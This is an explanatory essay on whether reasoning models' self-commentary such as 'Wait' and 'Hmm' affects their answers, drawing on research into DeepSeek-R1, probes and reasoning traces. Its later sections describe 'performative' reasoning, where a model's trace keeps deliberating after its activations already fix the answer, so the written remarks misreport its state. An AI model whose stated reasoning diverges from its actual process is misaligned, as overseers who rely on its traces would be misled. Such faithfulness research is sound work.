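# Whether reasoning models' comments on their own progress do any work

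## What self-commentary is and what it would mean for it to do work

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 and was, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), the first highly capable one to show its working to outsiders. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to thousands of words on a hard mathematics problem. Most of it consists of calculations, recalled facts and the setting up of cases. The trace also contains self-commentary, which is remarks on how the work is going, such as "Wait", "Hmm", "Okay, so" and "I think I'm confident now". These remarks contain no mathematics, and a person checking the solution could cross them all out without losing a step. A single word or short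 phrase of this kind is called a marker.

Researchers disagree about whether the remarks do any work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which traces the word "wait" through the training histories of open models, describes the function of such words as "actively disputed". The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "doing work" would mean for a word that a machine produces by sampling.

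### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the question and everything written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. Then it does the same again. If $q$ is the question and $x_t$ the token at step $t$,

$$x_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid q, x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

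The model produces the trace and the answer by the same procedure. As the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), traces "really are just text" that follows a special token and that ordinary software routes into a separate stream. A "Wait" therefore becomes part of the input to every later step, just as a number does. In that weak sense, every word in a trace does some work. The stronger claim, and the one worth testing, is that writing the word makes the model more likely to reach the right answer.

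Chance affects which token the model draws, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens. Temperature can change how often markers such as "wait" appear, so a raw count means little without the sampling settings. Kou and colleagues tested a reasoning version of OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of training. They found about 12 occurrences of "wait" per thousand tokens at temperature 1.0 and 76.5 at 0.6, where 29% of the responses hit the length limit.

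Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. If the model puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of three others, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it puts 25% on each of four tokens, the entropy is 2 bits. Entropy should be near zero after "2 + 1 =" and higher at the start of a new sentence, where "So", "Wait" and "Alternatively" may all be plausible.

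The model computes each distribution from its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces at every layer as it processes a token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from those activations, such as whether the current answer is right. If the probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. Because steering is an intervention, it can show that a direction has effects, which a probe alone cannot.

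Long traces come largely from reinforcement learning, and there the reward usually depends on the final answer alone. The recipe for R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, appears in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. Simple rules scored each one for a correct answer and for keeping the working inside the right tags. Each output $i$ with reward $r_i$ then got an advantage relative to its group,

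$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training made outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Nobody scored the wording of the trace. If "Wait" spread during training, it spread because it kept company with success, which is compatible with its causing the success and also with its merely being there (how one score per output reaches individual words is central to the case that markers are a learned style). R1 itself is a less clean specimen. For that model DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, and a safety model that scored the whole response, trace included.

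### The kinds of self-commentary

Five kinds turn up often enough to be worth telling apart.

- Hesitation and reversal, with "Wait" as the standard marker. R1, on a problem about seating people at a round table: "But wait, this seems different from the previous answer of 720."
- Orientation, where the model takes stock or tells itself what to do next. "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out this question" opens a trace on a medical case in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025).
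- Approval, of which "Good" is the shortest form. R1 closes one trace with "I think I'm confident now."
- Difficulty: "I'm stuck", or R1's "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". The problem in that case came from a grade-school set, and its solution is 2 + 1 = 3.
- Outbursts, such as "AAAAAA. I keep writing the wrong number!" from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which *Answer Thrashing*, a web summary of the company's system card, reproduces.

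Published schemes divide the same material differently. The closest category to self-commentary as a whole is the "Monitor" label in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), which adapts Alan Schoenfeld's account of how people solve mathematics problems. The label covers short interjections that have little problem-solving content and come between more substantial stages. The typical example is the one-word sentence "Wait." *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) distinguishes "aha markers" such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which signal a break in the line of reasoning, from "flow markers" such as "I'm doing", which confirm that the model is continuing. "Maybe" fits poorly in the first group because it can express doubt without any change of direction. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* excludes a general "I'm not sure" from its category of re-evaluation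 signals for roughly that reason.

Most experiments count keywords rather than use schemes this detailed, and their results depend considerably on which keywords they include. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflection it detected in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. That figure is partly a result of its keyword list, which includes "wait" and phrases like "re-examine" and "think again" but leaves out "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) compared the most common reflection words in Qwen3, gpt-oss and the finance model Fin-R1 and found heavy overlap, with six words on all three lists: "wait", "but", "maybe", "check", "hmm" and "alternative".

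A keyword also differs from reflection, which means checking, doubting or revising earlier reasoning. A model can recheck a sum without announcing it, or write "Wait" and then check nothing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) warns that counting "wait" and "try again" as self-reflection often produces false positives. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) partly addresses this by looking only at the first three words of each sentence, where "wait" is more likely to mark a reconsideration than to be part of the mathematics.

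### The "aha moment" and the shape of an R1 trace

Public interest in these words goes back to one passage, which an intermediate version of DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The intermediate version was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ for $a > 1$. It squared both sides, isolated the inner root, squared again and got a quartic in $x$. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

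DeepSeek published the passage and called it an aha moment for the researchers as well as for the model. BGR's *Developers caught DeepSeek R1 having an aha moment on its own* described the line as about as close as one gets to hearing someone think aloud. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that within days several groups claimed to have reproduced the effect in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, though the paper itself suggests that such training may not produce an aha moment.

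People have paid less attention to what the model does after the exclamation. In the printed excerpt, it goes back to the original equation, squares both sides, and proposes to square them again, repeating the steps it had just taken. The excerpt ends there, so it shows no insight following the most famous example of self-commentary, though one may have come later.

The supporting statistics are more substantial. DeepSeek-AI had three people draw up a list of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "verify", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length, and response length jumped. If the counts are raw totals, longer responses may explain some of the late spike.

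The traces of R1, the released model, follow a regular structure. Marjanović and colleagues annotated 400 of them across four tasks, using GPT-4o and checking its labels by hand, and distinguished four stages. The model first restates the problem and what it must find. It then works through to an interim answer in a long first pass, the "bloom cycle". Next, it reconsiders its work in "reconstruction cycles", which typically open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". It ends with a final decision. The first and last stages vary little in length between tasks, and most of the variation is in the reconstruction.

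In the grade-school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 gets a total of 3 bolts in its first pass. It then writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" and gets 3 again. It gets the same answer after "But, hold on, let me think again" and after "Alternatively". Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. On the round-table problem, R1 gets the correct answer, 720, in its first pass, then 240 by another method. It gets 240 again in its thirteenth cycle and has reached 480 by its twentieth. Its traces on harder mathematics problems repeat more five-word sequences and use a less varied vocabulary.

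They conclude that R1's remarks about its confidence are not faithful monitoring of the kind people do, because the model keeps re-examining conclusions just after declaring itself sure of them. They infer this from how the text looks, and they allow that moderate rumination may be useful verification. They also caution that some of the "Hmm" and "Okay, so" may come from R1's training before reinforcement learning, which used thousands of examples that DeepSeek had gathered for their conversational, human-like manner.

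### Three views, and what each predicts

On the instrumental view, self-commentary helps the model reach the answer by changing what it writes next. For example, writing "Wait" makes the model more likely to check its work and so catch errors.

According to the indicator view, self-commentary reflects an internal state, such as uncertainty, so a reader can learn about that state from the commentary even if the words have no effect.

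The incidental view is that self-commentary is a style models pick up from text and keep through training. On this view, the comments do no work and need not reflect anything beyond a habit of writing that way.

| Test | Instrumental view | Indicator view | Incidental view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the markers | Accuracy falls, mostly where the first attempt was wrong | Accuracy holds, but readers lose a signal | Accuracy holds and traces get shorter |
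| Add markers | The model checks more and repairs some errors | Little gain, since the word arrives without the state behind it | No gain beyond what any extra text would bring |
| Read internal states | Activations shift after the marker, and the next steps change with them | A probe finds doubt, or a change of answer, at or before the marker | No link, except to the state that makes the word itself likely |
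| Forecast correctness from markers | Markers precede successful repairs | Markers of doubt go with wrong answers, markers of approval with right ones | No forecast once difficulty and length are held fixed |

The table includes an exception under "read internal states" because every token is computed from the activations, so some internal state always predicts "Wait". The indicator view requires that state to represent something else as well, such as a mistake in the working. Question difficulty complicates the forecasting entry. Hard questions produce both long traces full of "Wait" and wrong answers, so difficulty alone will usually produce a correlation between the word and failure.

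An experiment that adds words to a reasoning trace needs a control. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares traces to mumbling under one's breath to jog the memory, where the words help but it barely matters which words they are. If he is right, inserting "Wait" could raise accuracy, but a row of dots might work as well. That would suggest that extra tokens help, but would hardly be evidence that self-commentary does.

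Different views may also be right about different words. "Wait" might steer the reasoning, while "Okay, so" is a habit and "I'm stuck" is a sign of real difficulty. Even a single word in one model can fit more than one view. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an inserted arithmetic error, and looked for "wait" in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the word appeared after 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. After it, those figures rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. The word therefore carries information about errors, but it also appears when there is no error.

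### Which models outsiders can study

All of this requires the raw trace, which the leading closed laboratories do not release. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see reasoning tokens only in summarized form, "for safety". The company supplies raw traces with gpt-oss, its open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says it will not do so for its hosted models for now. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold theirs. When OpenAI published the reasoning behind a celebrated mathematical proof in 2026, it released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers cannot use it to count how often the original model wrote "Wait". For closed models, outsiders mostly have the excerpts that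 companies choose to publish.

Most of the experiments use open-weight models (R1, the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, Qwen3, OLMo-3 and gpt-oss), many of which date from 2025. The reinforcement-learning runs that Kou and colleagues examined involve models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on English mathematics, and they list frontier-scale training among the things they could not test. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings on small open models may not carry over to the newest products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that one well-known critique, from Apple, stopped applying with GPT-5.5. That critique concerned accuracy on hard puzzles, not markers, and OpenAI withholds the raw traces needed to check whether the same is true of findings about markers. Transfer is doubtful even among open models, since Marjanović and colleagues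 found that Qwen3 reasons much as R1 does but gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

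## The view that the words steer the reasoning

The instrumental view depends on words like "Wait" changing what a model writes next. People who write "Wait" in the middle of an argument usually go on to object to something, so "Wait, that should be a minus sign" sounds more natural than "Wait, and the next term is 6". A language model that has learned to predict such text will make an objection more probable after "Wait" than after "So". The objection leads to a check, which sometimes catches an error.

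A small example shows how much the word could matter. All the probabilities in it are invented. A model has finished a calculation and is about to begin a sentence. It draws "Wait" with probability 0.1 and "So" with probability 0.9. After "Wait" it rechecks the calculation with probability 0.8, and after "So" with probability 0.05. The calculation is wrong 40% of the time. A check repairs half of the wrong results and spoils 5% of the right ones. If $c$ is the probability of a check, the probability of ending up with the right result is

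$$0.6 + c\,(0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.05) = 0.6 + 0.17c$$

This comes to 61% after "So" and 74% after "Wait". The activations were the same up to the draw, and chance alone picked the word, so the word caused the entire 13-point difference by changing what was likely to follow.

The gain also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the calculation is wrong only 5% of the time, the same check fixes 2.5 results in a hundred and spoils 4.75. So the instrumental view implies that markers help on hard problems and may do slight harm on easy ones.

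### Where the model has a choice

A word can redirect a trace only if the model might have written a different one, and usually one word is much more likely than the rest. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672, which is roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss if the figure is in natural-log units. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "unless". Wang and colleagues call the top fifth "forking tokens" because the token picked at those points can send the reasoning in different directions.

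They tested the idea by setting the temperature separately for forking tokens and for other tokens. Lowering it for forking tokens hurt scores more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for forking tokens worked much better than raising it for the others, because raising it for the others could produce nonsense.

Wang and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning in which only the highest-entropy 20% of tokens contributed to each update, instead of every token as usual. They compared the result with ordinary training from the same base models.

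| Qwen3 base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, forking tokens only | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, forking tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| 14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens made it markedly worse. This is good evidence that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from a few decision points. It is weaker evidence about self-commentary, because Wang and colleagues selected tokens by entropy, not meaning. Their list of high-entropy words also includes "suppose", "since" and "thus", which open a case, give a reason or draw a conclusion. The table could look the same even if "wait" contributed nothing and all the improvement came from "suppose".

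Markers of both doubt and approval seem to appear at points where the model could easily have written something else. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for the least probable sentences in the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On logic puzzles, these included "Hmm." and "Good.", with probabilities as low as 5% and 3%.

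Another line of evidence concerns what the model's activations contain when it writes these words. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \iint p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

If four answers are equally likely and a clue rules out two of them, uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, and the clue carries 1 bit of information about the answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, wanted this quantity for two things: the model's last-layer activations at each token of its trace, and the activations it produces when it reads the correct answer. Nobody can compute the integral accurately for vectors that long, so they used a stand-in called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion,

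$$\text{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are tables of the similarities within each set of $n$ items and $H$ is a matrix that centres them. The score is high when items that are alike in the first set are also alike in the second. It measures dependence, and its values aren't in bits.

On 100 competition mathematics problems, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. Qian and colleagues counted a token as a peak if its score was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens in six reasoning models, and were less pronounced in the corresponding models without reasoning training. The words at the peaks included "Hmm", "Wait", "Okay", "So" and "Therefore".

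Qian and colleagues measured the activations from which the model draws each word, which it computes before the word exists. A peak at "Wait" therefore can't be an effect of that word delivering information about the answer, and it fits the indicator view at least as well as the steering view. The list of words at the peaks is also broad. "So", "Let" and "The" are among the most common in several models, and "To", "the" and "we" are prominent in one of them, QwQ-32B. Finally, the traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests a cut-off at 512. R1-style traces on hard problems run to thousands of tokens, so the peaks may mostly reflect how traces begin.

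Qian and colleagues also prove that the probability of error is at most half the uncertainty about the answer that remains once all the activations are known. But the proof assumes the best possible guess from those activations, which the model may not make. In a more practical test, they passed the activations through one layer a second time whenever an 8-billion-parameter model wrote one of the peak words, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by a fifth. This shows that extra computation at those points can help, but the intervention leaves the words themselves unchanged.

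### Written doubt and silent errors

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the fullest theory of why the words themselves should matter. They distinguish text that advances the solution from "epistemic verbalization", which means writing down one's uncertainty. A model may compute some internal sign that its working is unreliable, but they argue that this doubt is "inert" unless the model writes it down, because only written tokens feed into later steps.

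This argument is too strong as stated. While a model writes, it can use stored activations from earlier tokens as well as the words, so an unwritten doubt can have some influence. A weaker version still holds, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. A doubt that forms near the top of the network therefore reaches only the top layers at the next step. If the model writes the doubt down, the words enter at the bottom and pass through every layer.

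Kim and colleagues add a formal result. Let $H_t$ be the uncertainty about the answer after $t$ tokens. They assume that whenever $H_t$ is above a threshold $\eta$, writing a token of doubt lowers it by at least $\delta$, and that the model writes such a token with probability at least $\rho$. Then the expected number of tokens $\tau$ before uncertainty falls to the threshold has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0]}{\rho\,\delta}$$

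(The printed numerator is $\mathbb{E}[H_0]-\eta$, which is slightly too small because the last step can overshoot the threshold.) To use invented values, if initial uncertainty is 3 bits, one token in fifty expresses doubt, and each of those tokens reduces uncertainty by 0.25 bits, the limit is 600 tokens. Occasional doubt is therefore enough, even without a visible contradiction to trigger it.

The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because the dispute is about whether writing "Wait" reduces uncertainty. The proof also assumes that no token ever increases uncertainty. Kim and colleagues define uncertainty by the model's own predictions, so zero uncertainty means that the model has settled on an answer, which could be wrong.

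Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They begin with what they call silent divergence, where the working has gone wrong but nothing in it looks wrong. Ordinary models rarely recover from this. In 4,800 attempts each at mathematics problems, six ordinary models went wrong, noticed and reached the right answer at most 44 times each. Four reasoning models did so between 622 and 755 times each. In 22% to 35% of these recoveries, no overt error had prompted the correction.

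Most such doubts are false alarms. A GPT-5 judge found that only 24.4% of the unprompted doubts it examined were about working that was wrong. Kim and colleagues reply that doubting too often is better than never doubting. That is right as long as needless checks seldom damage correct work, which they do 5% of the time in the example above.

To test whether expressing doubt causes recovery, researchers took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, which seldom express doubt by themselves. They cut each attempt off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and had the model continue, either directly or after an added phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The phrases gave no hint of where the mistake was. With them, the models recovered from around 15% of the failures. Without them, the models still recovered from some failures when cut off early, but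 from almost none at the 90% mark, where the phrases gave the largest advantage. The wording made little difference, though "Wait" did slightly better than "Hmm".

This is the most direct support for the instrumental view so far, because the experimenters chose when the doubt appeared. But it lacks a control that uses a neutral sentence of similar length. When an attempt is 90% complete, the model is about to give its answer, so any interruption that kept it working might have rescued a few attempts.

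A model can also express doubt without changing its reasoning. One problem asked for the smallest sphere that can hold any box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. Qwen3-8B-Base wrote an identity involving $a+b+c$, remarked that it didn't have $a+b+c$ and needed another approach, and then wrote the same identity again. The remark was true and relevant, but the model was still repeating this cycle at step 245.

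Yang and colleagues claim that a conversational tone helps models avoid loops of this kind. They compared four "aha" models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, with four ordinary instruction-tuned models of matching size, on logic and arithmetic puzzles of increasing difficulty. The aha models began sentences with "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay", and the others with words like "First" and "According". Yang and colleagues scored the tone at the start of each sentence as

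$$\log\frac{P_A + \epsilon}{P_R + \epsilon}$$

where $P_A$ is the total probability of a list of conversational openings, $P_R$ that of a list of plain reasoning openings such as "Calculate", and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. The average score rose with difficulty in both groups, but only the aha models went above zero, where conversational openings become the likelier kind.

They then counted three types of collapse: drifting into another language, repeating a string of words until the space ran out, and circling through the same line of reasoning. The aha models almost never switched languages or reasoned in circles. They repeated strings of words more often than the ordinary models on easy puzzles, and less often only above difficulty level 5. The instrumental view would predict this pattern, but the comparison can't establish the cause. Training on R1's outputs changes a model's methods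 and answer length as well as its tone, and any of these could prevent a loop. A further claim, that aha models represent difficulty differently inside, rests on clustering scores between −0.045 and 0.010. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and scores this close to zero mean that the clusters hardly exist.

### Teaching a model to check

Researchers can separate these ingredients better by choosing what a model learns to write. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times 4$. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

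Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore first trained Llama on examples, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed backtracking alone or combined with checking and other strategies. After the same reinforcement learning, this version of Llama matched or beat Qwen.

Two controls make the result convincing. One set of examples had empty reasoning, and another had reasoning of the usual length made up of placeholder tokens. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with both, which is evidence against the suggestion that any extra tokens would be enough, at least for preparing a model for training. Another set contained only wrong solutions that still included checking and backtracking. It worked as well as the correct examples, so Llama evidently needed the pattern of work from the examples rather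 than the right answers.

In a test in the opposite direction, Kim and colleagues told models to solve problems without expressing doubt, kept 800 traces that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned each model on its own doubt-free traces. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fell from 80% to 43.3%, or from 24 problems solved to 13. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, a difference of only four problems, from five to one. Kim and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the original models, but a better comparison would be with the same models fine-tuned on 800 of their ordinary traces. Problems that a model can solve without hesitating are also probably easier than average, so the fine-tuning may have taught the models to be brief as well as confident.

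Adding doubt by the same method gives mixed results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on a public set of 800 traces that contain "wait" 77 times on average. Some models improved by as much as 2.6 times on AIME 2024. Others got substantially worse, and Kim and colleagues found that these had given words such as "Wait" very low probabilities before the fine-tuning.

A model can also learn to write "wait" without learning the full skill that goes with it. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B and trained on R1's traces, one on about 800,000 examples and the other, s1.1-32B, on about 1,000. They stopped each trace at successive points, made the model answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. In successful traces, this probability usually jumped at one point instead of rising steadily. Before the jump, s1.1-32B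 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the other model. But each "wait" from the model trained on more examples was about four times as likely to precede a rise of over 80% in the probability of the correct answer.

In terms of the invented example, s1.1-32B has learned to say "Wait" but has a lower repair rate. This fits a version of the instrumental view in which the word is useful because of what training has associated with it. Hwang and colleagues call their findings correlational, and another of their results shows why. In the model with more training, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in wrong traces and 15.4% in right ones. They infer that the model uses the word to try to correct bad reasoning, but hard problems would produce the same gap even if the word corrected nothing.

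### The word or the checking

Nearly all of this evidence is about checking, and a model can check its work without announcing it. Gandhi and colleagues found that early in training, Qwen would write comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without commenting on them, until it found the answer. Yang and colleagues mention a replication of R1-style training in which a model learned complex self-correction without ever adopting the conversational tone. Kim and colleagues say that "Wait" is a surface sign and not the mechanism. On a single AIME problem, they found that mutual information tended to rise where the model evaluated its work, but a "Hmm" with no evaluation attached did not raise it.

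A defender of the instrumental view can concede that the exact wording doesn't matter. If "Hold on" produces the same check as "Wait", it steers the reasoning just as well. The defender only needs to claim that a model is more likely to check its work after writing some such phrase than it would be at the same point without one.

It would be much more damaging to this view if the model were already going to check. In that case "Wait" is only the first word of the check, and a model that drew "So" instead would still check, by writing "So let me verify that". Suppose that in the invented example the probability of a check after "So" is 0.7 instead of 0.05. Accuracy is then 72% after "So" and 74% after "Wait", and the effect shrinks from 13 points to less than two. Everything else in the example stays the same, and an objection still nearly always follows "Wait".

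So the size of the effect depends on what the model does when it doesn't write the word. The base models in the experiment by Kim and colleagues usually carried on with the mistake, so a phrase of doubt could help a lot. A reasoning model has many other ways to begin a check, so the phrase may help much less. Experimenters can measure this effect by banning the markers, inserting them, or scoring how much each step affects the final answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the prior question of whether the changes of direction that follow these words correct anything.

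## The view that the words report the model's internal state

On the indicator view, uncertainty makes a model more likely both to write "Wait" and to check its work. A reader could therefore learn from the word that something had prompted the check, even if the model would have checked without writing it. Similarly, a chess player's frown doesn't help the player find a better move, but someone watching can learn from it that the position is difficult.

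People tend to write "wait" when they notice a problem, so training on human text rewards a model for making the word more likely when its activations contain signs of an error. This is a good reason to expect the word to reflect the model's internal state. Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers does not specifically discourage this connection.

This view is right only if the model's activations contain information about how the work is going and its remarks vary with that information. Probes provide strong evidence that the activations contain it. The evidence that the remarks vary with it is fairly good for whole responses but poor for single words.

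### Information about right and wrong answers

A reasoning model usually reaches several intermediate answers before it settles on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's activations reveal which of these answers are right. They took traces from QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1, and cut each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check" began a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each piece and labelled it right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small probe to predict this label from the activations at the end of the piece.

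The probe was judged by the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this chance was 0.82 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 0.84 on the competition problems of MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The scores also worked fairly well as probabilities, and on MATH they differed from the actual frequency of right answers by about 0.03 on average. A probe on an ordinary chat model from the same family did much worse, which suggests that training on long traces strengthens the model's internal information about whether an answer is right.

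Zhang and colleagues also report that the activations indicate whether an answer will be right before the model has written it. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and peaked at 79%. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have scored only about two points below that peak. Reasoning models also tend to reach the same answer repeatedly, so an early prediction may partly reflect an answer that is already in the trace.

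The models don't use this information well. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe put an answer's chance of being right at 90%, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 85% cut tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%.

Their counts also allow a rough check on whether "wait" and similar phrases signal a wrong answer. The same model's traces on 1,317 GSM8K questions contained 11,228 pieces, and about 71% of the intermediate answers were right. Only the last piece for each question has no new attempt after it, so at least two-thirds of the new attempts must have followed a right answer. On easy problems, then, these phrases are poor evidence that the answer just before them is wrong.

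### Three ways to read the current answer

The most direct test of the indicator view compares what a model writes with the answer it is heading for. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this test on DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated version of R1) and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps of reasoning.

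They read the model's current answer in three ways at successive points in the trace:

- An attention probe takes the activations of all the tokens so far, weights some more heavily than others, and outputs a probability for each option. Boppana and colleagues trained it to predict the option that the model would finally choose, whether right or wrong.
- For a forced answer, they cut the trace short, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter.
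- An outside reader, Gemini-2.5-Flash, saw only the text so far. It had to name the option that the model was leaning towards, or answer "N/A" if the text gave no sign, and it had instructions not to solve the question itself.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing without revealing that confidence. They measure this by how far the probe or the forced answer is ahead of the outside reader. *Reasoning Theater*, a project page by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the team work, says the term isn't meant to imply deception.

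On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe predicted R1's final answer 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe on a single token's activations reached at most 31.85%, where chance is about 25%. Single tokens therefore don't reliably carry the answer, and the attention probe has to find the informative ones. A probe with access to so many tokens might in principle work out the answer itself. An identical probe trained on random labels scored only 28.24%, which is some evidence against this. The forced answers are stronger evidence, because they come from the model and were also accurate from the start.

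At first, the outside reader was far behind the probe on these questions. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. R1's remark was a poor guide to its internal state.

On GPQA-Diamond, all three readings began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared the slopes of the accuracy curves. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations do. For R1, the slopes for the probe and the outside reader differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was still partly performative on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

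Some of the gap exists because the outside reader was told to answer "N/A" rather than guess early. If a model goes through four options in turn, the reader has nothing to report, even if the model is only being thorough. The gap therefore shows what the text discloses, but not that the rest of the text was useless.

Stopping the model early tests that more directly. Goodfire gives results for stopping once the probe reaches 95% confidence and taking the probe's answer:

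| Model | Questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% on the two sets but doesn't name a threshold. Either way, most of the trace on an easy question rarely changes the answer, so any "Wait" in that part can't add much to accuracy. If such remarks report uncertainty, they should also be rare there.

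### Fewer second thoughts in confident responses

Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to find inflection points, which are steps where the model backtracks, has a realization or reconsiders. They listed cues such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Oh" in the instructions but told Gemini to include only genuine changes of course. The counts are therefore closer to a measure of reflection than to a count of those words.

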